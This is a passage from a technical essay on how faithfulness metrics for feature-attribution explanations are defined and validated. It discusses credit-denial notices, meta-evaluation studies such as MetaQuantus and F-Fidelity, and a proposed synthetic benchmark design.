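Each score ranks a different map highest. Infidelity here changes one feature at a time, and feature 1 has a large effect when the other three are on, so the map that gives feature 1 a high attribution does best on infidelity. The other two scores switch features off in pairs, and features 1 and 2 have very little effect by themselves.

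Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree in this way only if features interact, since the same features score best on both in an additive model. Infidelity can disagree with them even in an additive model, because it depends on the sizes of the attributions. If two features contribute 3 and 2, the map (2.4, 2.5) has a much lower infidelity than (10, 0), although only the second map ranks the feature with the larger contribution first.

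Shanklin and colleagues argue that scores disagree because researchers make one incomplete idea of faithfulness precise in different ways, rather than because they have rival ideas of it or measure the same quantity with different errors. An attribution map doesn't come with a definite claim, so someone has to decide whether it is supposed to predict changes, rank features or pick out a sufficient set, and then justify that decision by the setting in which people use the explanation.

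This seems right for the scores in the table. But their formula covers only scores that evaluate an explanation using the model's outputs, so it is not surprising that these scores share a standard of accuracy. Zhang and McMillan's test for pathway rerouting examines the network's internal workings, and someone who considers that essential does have a different idea of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues mention this view but do not analyse it.

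### What a credit-denial notice settles

Their main example is credit denial in the US, where the lender must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons". These must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. They group related features into factors and choose a reference profile that the lender would approve. Shapley values then give each factor a share of the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the notice.

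Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure implicitly maximizes a faithfulness score. Let $N$ be the set of $k$ factors named in the notice, and $D$ a random group of factors that the test replaces with their values in the reference profile. The score is

$$\text{Corr}_{D}\Big(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\Big)$$

where $s$ is the log-odds of default and $x^{\setminus D}$ is the application after the replacement. A notice scores well if replacing more of its named factors goes with a larger fall in the predicted risk. The lender has to choose the reference profile and decide how to treat factors that act together.

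The setting largely determines the reference. A notice explains why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, and should show the applicant where it fell short. Both purposes favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The official interpretation of the rules gives weaker support for this choice, because one of its examples compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark, but another uses the average of all applicants. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

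How to treat joint effects remains an open question. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had the applicant's credit use wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

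Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so the ranking assigns no effect to either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules and purposes of the notice do not decisively favour either treatment.

They do not discuss input noise, but the same reasoning seems to favour explaining the single input here. The lender denied one application based on the figures on file, which the applicant can check. If the denial depended on a figure being in a narrow range that most similar applications would fall outside, averaging over those applications could drop the reason from the notice, and the official interpretation forbids leaving out a principal reason.

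## How to tell whether a faithfulness metric is right

Once researchers have decided whether an explanation should describe one input or its neighbourhood, they know what to measure, but they still have to check that a given score measures it. Because the true attributions are unknown, some tests check only that a metric is consistent. In others, researchers apply the metric to cases where they already know part of the answer.

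### Agreement between images and between metrics

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed two terms from psychological testing. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. They treated each image as an examiner who uses the metric to rank the attribution methods, and asked how well the examiners agreed. Their statistic, Krippendorff's α, is

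$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random.

They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which ignores the network, on one CIFAR-10 network with 10,000 test images. The first two rows below are for the average drop in output over the first 100 pixels removed (AOPC). The last row is for the correlation between pixels' attribution scores and the drops in output when each pixel is replaced alone.

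| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean colour, without | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Agreement values below 0.65 often count as unreliable, and the best value here was only 0.48. It dropped to 0.37 without the edge detector, so some of the agreement came from the edge detector's map, which any useful metric should score poorly.

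A low α doesn't prove that a metric is wrong. If one method really is more faithful on some images and another is more faithful on others, even a perfect metric would rank them inconsistently across images. Tomsett and colleagues state that a valid metric must be reliable, and *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which adapts two of their tests, makes the same claim. That holds for repeated measurements of the same thing, but α compares measurements on different images.

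Tomsett and colleagues also correlated different metrics with each other across images. For SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, the two AOPC scores had a correlation of 0.77. A large drop is good when the test removes the most relevant pixels first and bad when it removes the least relevant first. So if they correlated the scores as defined, SHAP mostly did well in one test on the same images where it did badly in the other. Probably some images lose their prediction easily whichever pixels the test removes, and both scores partly measure that.

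### How an artefact can make a metric look reliable

Suppose method A is truly better than method B by 0.05 on average, and the difference varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an exact metric ranks A first on 69% of images. Another metric might add 0.30 to B's score on every image because B's scattered pixels disrupt the network. That metric ranks B first on 99% of images, so its rankings are much more consistent than the exact metric's, even though A is better on average.

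Similarly, in the least-relevant-first test, Tomsett and colleagues got the same ranking of methods with both fills, with the edge detector among the best. Edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting these areas with the mean colour removes little that the network needs. The stable insertion rankings on the ResNet50 may also reflect such a bias.

### Small and large disturbances

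Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, propose a test called MetaQuantus. It adds noise to the input or the network's weights, computes new attribution maps and scores them again. A minor disturbance leaves the predicted class unchanged, and the scores should then stay about the same. A disruptive disturbance changes the class, and the scores should then change too. The result is an average of four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

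- the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the scores before and after a minor disturbance
- the share of attribution methods that keep their rank after a minor disturbance
- one minus the p-value after a disruptive disturbance
- the share of scores that get worse after a disruptive disturbance

On ImageNet, pixel flipping scored 0.698. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the total attribution of random sets of pixels with the drop in the model's output when those pixels are replaced, scored 0.480, the lowest of the ten metrics tested. After minor disturbances, pixel flipping kept about 71% of the ranks of the three attribution methods the same. Faithfulness correlation kept only 33% to 34%, which is no better than chance, since random rankings of three methods would keep a third of the ranks on average.

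Averaging over random draws doesn't make a metric reliable if there are too few draws or the quantity itself is unstable. Hedström and colleagues suggest that random sampling may make a metric more reliable, because the robustness and randomization metrics use it and had the highest overall scores, but faithfulness correlation also samples at random.

The p-values are also an awkward measure of stability. If minor noise moves the scores up and down at random, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. A well-behaved metric would then get about 0.875 overall instead of 1. A small, consistent shift can produce a much lower p-value. Complexity, a measure of how spread out a map is, kept every rank after minor input noise but had an average p-value of only 0.170. It doesn't use the model's output, so its stable ranks are unrelated to faithfulness.

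MetaQuantus requires scores to get worse after a disruptive disturbance, which can penalize a correct metric. Gradient saliency has zero infidelity on any linear model, including one with random weights. That score is right, but MetaQuantus would count the unchanged score as a failure to react. Hedström and colleagues don't expect metrics to reach 1 on this requirement in practice, and they warn that reliability doesn't imply validity.

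### Real maps against random ones

Chan and colleagues use a simpler requirement, that a metric should rank real explanations above random ones. On text, Zhao and Aletras' soft comprehensiveness score did so only slightly more often than chance.

The test assumes that real attributions are better than random ones, which isn't always true. Basu and Chakraborty's chance baselines suggest that some gradient attributions for language models are worse than random words, and a metric that detects this would do worse on the test. A metric can also pass for the wrong reason. Nieradzik and colleagues' metric always ranked the random map last, yet it favours gradient methods. Requiring a map to beat an edge detector is stricter, but it doesn't remove this kind of bias either.

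### Maps made worse on purpose

Researchers can add increasing amounts of noise to a good map to create a set of maps whose order of quality they know. Zheng and colleagues did this to test F-Fidelity, their score based on fine-tuning with random masks. For images, they made six versions of each map, with noise proportions from 0 to 1. They then calculated the drop in accuracy for explanation sizes from 5% to 95% of the input and correlated the area under the resulting curve with the amount of noise.

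The table shows the rank correlations when the test removes the top features. The ideal value is −1, since noisier maps should cause smaller drops. Plain removal removes the whole explanation at each size, much like a deletion test. Robust fidelity removes a random part of the explanation but doesn't fine-tune the model.

| Data and model | Starting map | Plain removal | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
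|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Activity sensors, convolutional network | Integrated Gradients | 0.78 | −0.90 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
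| Boiler sensors, LSTM | Integrated Gradients | −0.98 | −0.99 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Film reviews, LSTM | Integrated Gradients | −1.00 | not tested | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Film reviews, transformer | Integrated Gradients | −0.94 | not tested | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Plain removal and ROAR sometimes ranked the maps almost backwards, which is a serious failure if the starting maps were good. Robust fidelity was perfect in seven of the eight rows, so most of the improvement came from removing only a random part of the explanation. Fine-tuning made a clear difference for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100 and also helped on the boiler data when the test removed the less important features instead. The ideal correlation there is +1, and F-Fidelity reached 0.86, compared with 0.53 for robust fidelity and 0.22 for plain removal.

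On text, plain removal did about as well as F-Fidelity. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest first measuring how much accuracy the model loses when random features are missing, and using plain removal if the loss is small.

The known order depends on the starting map being better than noise. If Grad-CAM highlights the wrong part of a small image, adding noise could improve the map. Noise also breaks Grad-CAM's solid patches into scattered pixels, and removing those may disrupt the original network more, which could explain the 0.81 for plain removal. For ROAR, mask leakage is a more likely explanation, because noise destroys the mask's outline.

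A metric biased towards solid patches could pass the same test without measuring importance. Moving whole patches to random places would be a useful additional test, because it would degrade a map without changing its texture. But a metric that correctly ranks damaged versions of one map could still be unfair when used to compare Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients.

### Planted features

Another approach is to build data in which only certain features predict the answer. *ChaosMining* (2024) does this with three kinds of data:

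- Numerical inputs have a few features that determine the target through a known formula, along with (by default) 100 irrelevant features filled with random values.
- Images have a small CIFAR-10 picture pasted onto random noise or a photograph of a flower.
- Audio inputs have ten channels, of which only the first contains the spoken command that the network must recognize.

In *ChaosMining*, plain gradient saliency usually found the planted features best, though feature ablation, a form of occlusion, did better when the small picture was always in the centre of a flower photograph. These results don't show which faithfulness metric is right, because the benchmark mainly evaluates attribution methods. That would require computing deletion, infidelity and other scores for the same maps and comparing the rankings. The benchmark's noise also fills irrelevant features, so it doesn't test what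 happens when noise disturbs the relevant ones.

A network doesn't necessarily use a predictive feature. In *ChaosMining*, attribution methods were better at finding the planted features when the network predicted better. The wider networks predicted worse, possibly because they memorized irrelevant features. If a network did memorize them, a faithful attribution map should highlight them, but the benchmark would count that as an error.

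Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, show that how well an attribution method does can depend heavily on the shape of the planted feature. They marked CIFAR-100 images with numbers in square patches, or with horizontal stripes that encoded the class in binary. They designed one attribution method to favour squares and another to favour stripes. Each did well on the dataset it was designed for and badly on the other dataset.

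ROAD ranked the method designed for squares first on images with square marks and last on ordinary CIFAR-100 images. Li and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against evaluating attribution methods on planted data. The result is more encouraging as a test of ROAD, because the squares contain the evidence in the marked images but have no special role in the ordinary ones.

They also tested ROAR with two masks that both removed the informative centre of the image. One also removed a small area at the edge whose position depended on the class. After retraining, accuracy was 0.66 with the mask that removed only the centre and 0.88 with the other, so the ROAR score was affected by the network using the mask itself to predict the class.

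#### Models with a known formula

With a linear model, we know what the model uses because its formula gives each input's exact contribution. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* used a linear digit classifier to test the pointing game, which checks whether an attribution map's highest-scoring pixel is inside a box around the object. Changing the weights of one corner pixel raised every class score equally, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The corner pixel now contributed the most, so the pointing-game score fell from 100% to 0%, even though the map was still exact.

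Even here, the right answer depends on which output is measured. The corner pixel has the largest effect on the raw class score but none on the probabilities, because it raises all the class scores by the same amount. Accuracy can also mislead, because removing a feature that supports a rival class more than the right one, like the goldfish's fin, can make the model more likely to predict the right class. ROAR and F-Fidelity both use accuracy, so tests of these metrics need to account for this.

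### What noise-averaged scores have faced

None of these studies tested robust insertion, robust deletion or robust overall. Related scores that average over other kinds of randomness have had mixed results.

| Test | Robust insertion and deletion | Related scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between images | Not tested | Not tested |
| Minor and disruptive disturbances | Not tested | Faithfulness correlation did poorly |
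| Real against random maps | Not tested | Soft comprehensiveness was close to chance |
| Maps made worse on purpose | Not tested | Robust fidelity mostly passed |
| Planted features | Not tested | Not tested |

Gan and colleagues showed that smoothed maps can score better on noisy copies, but this doesn't test whether the scores are right. Robust scores would probably do well on the minor disturbances in MetaQuantus if each run reused the same noise draws, because that noise is at most 0.001, while Gan and colleagues' uniform noise goes up to 0.1. Passing would therefore be weak evidence that the scores are right. A better test would use maps made worse on purpose, especially if some of them marked fragile features and others marked robust ones.

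### A design for comparing the metrics

A fair comparison needs images whose important features are known, and a way to remove those features without producing unfamiliar inputs. Researchers could generate images with a smooth background and up to three 16-pixel patterns: a bright one, a faint checkerboard, and a conspicuous decoy. Each pattern would appear in half of the images, independently of the others. The network would learn to add 0.4 to its output if the bright pattern is present and 0.6 if the checkerboard is present, and to ignore the decoy.

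Because the images are synthetic, the researchers can redraw any of them without one of its patterns. The redrawn image is as familiar to the network as the original, so the change in output gives the pattern's true effect, even if the network didn't learn exactly what they intended. They can also redraw noisy copies and average the effects. If Gaussian noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best linear detector of a known pattern with amplitude $a$ and $m$ pixels has a signal-to-noise ratio of

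$$\frac{a\sqrt m}{\sigma}$$

With $\sigma=0.1$, this is 20 for a bright pattern of amplitude 0.5 and 0.8 for a faint one of amplitude 0.02. The faint pattern should therefore matter more on clean images and the bright one on noisy copies.

The candidate maps would include hand-made ones that rank the faint pattern, the bright pattern or the decoy first, as well as an edge detector and real attribution methods. In half of the data sets, the 16 pixels of each pattern would be scattered instead of adjacent, which would reveal any bias towards speckled or solid maps. The researchers would then cross three factors, giving 36 combinations:

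| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Replacement value | Mean colour, Gaussian noise with the same mean, noisy linear imputation, redrawing |
| Input noise | None, Gaussian, brightness |
| Smoothing noise | None, Gaussian, brightness |

Each metric would be scored by the share of map pairs it ranks correctly, first against the effects on clean images and then against the average effects on noisy copies. If a metric did well on one and badly on the other, that would show which of the two it measures. Robust scores should divide the average area by the average output, so that a few ruined predictions can't dominate.

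If $R_{ab}$ is again the robust score for smoothing noise $a$ and input noise $b$, the average benefit of matching them is

$$M=\tfrac12\,(R_{aa}+R_{bb}-R_{ab}-R_{ba})$$

Any general advantage of one kind of smoothing cancels, as does any general difficulty of one kind of input noise.

Every combination needs its own random-order control, made of random groups with the same size and shape as the patterns. The metrics should also use the same noise draws for every map. If scores vary between images with variance $\sigma_x^2$ and between draws with variance $\sigma_d^2$, the variance of the average over $N$ images and $K$ independent draws per image is

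$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_d^2}{NK}$$

With standard deviations of 0.2 between images and 0.3 between draws, 500 images with 10 draws each give a 95% interval of about ±0.019. Using 100 draws per image narrows it only to ±0.018, while using 1,000 images with 10 draws each narrows it to ±0.014 and takes a fifth as much computation as the 100-draw option. The intervals should also cover several separately trained networks, because more images or draws would not reduce the variation between networks.

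Three variants would test weaknesses that the basic design can't. In the first, the bright and faint patterns always appear together, so fine-tuning could shift the network from relying on one to relying on the other. In the second, the output is 1 if either pattern is present, so the patterns interact. The third replaces one pattern with a repeated texture that imputation could restore from the surrounding pixels.

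| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion are sound enough to keep | With one fill for both curves, the faint pattern ranks first on clean images under every fill | The order changes with the fill |
| The model should first train on masked inputs | The fine-tuned model gives the right order where the original doesn't, and the patterns' effects stay the same | Fine-tuning changes which pattern the model uses |
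| Removed features need natural replacements | Imputation agrees with redrawing better than mean colour or noise does | Imputation restores the evidence, or works only for scattered pixels |
| Scores should average over noisy copies | Robust scores rank the bright pattern first and favour smoothed maps even when the two kinds of noise differ | Smoothed maps win only when the noise matches |
| Explanations should face many random perturbations | Infidelity and similar scores find joint effects that a single deletion curve misses | They do no better than deletion curves when the patterns interact |
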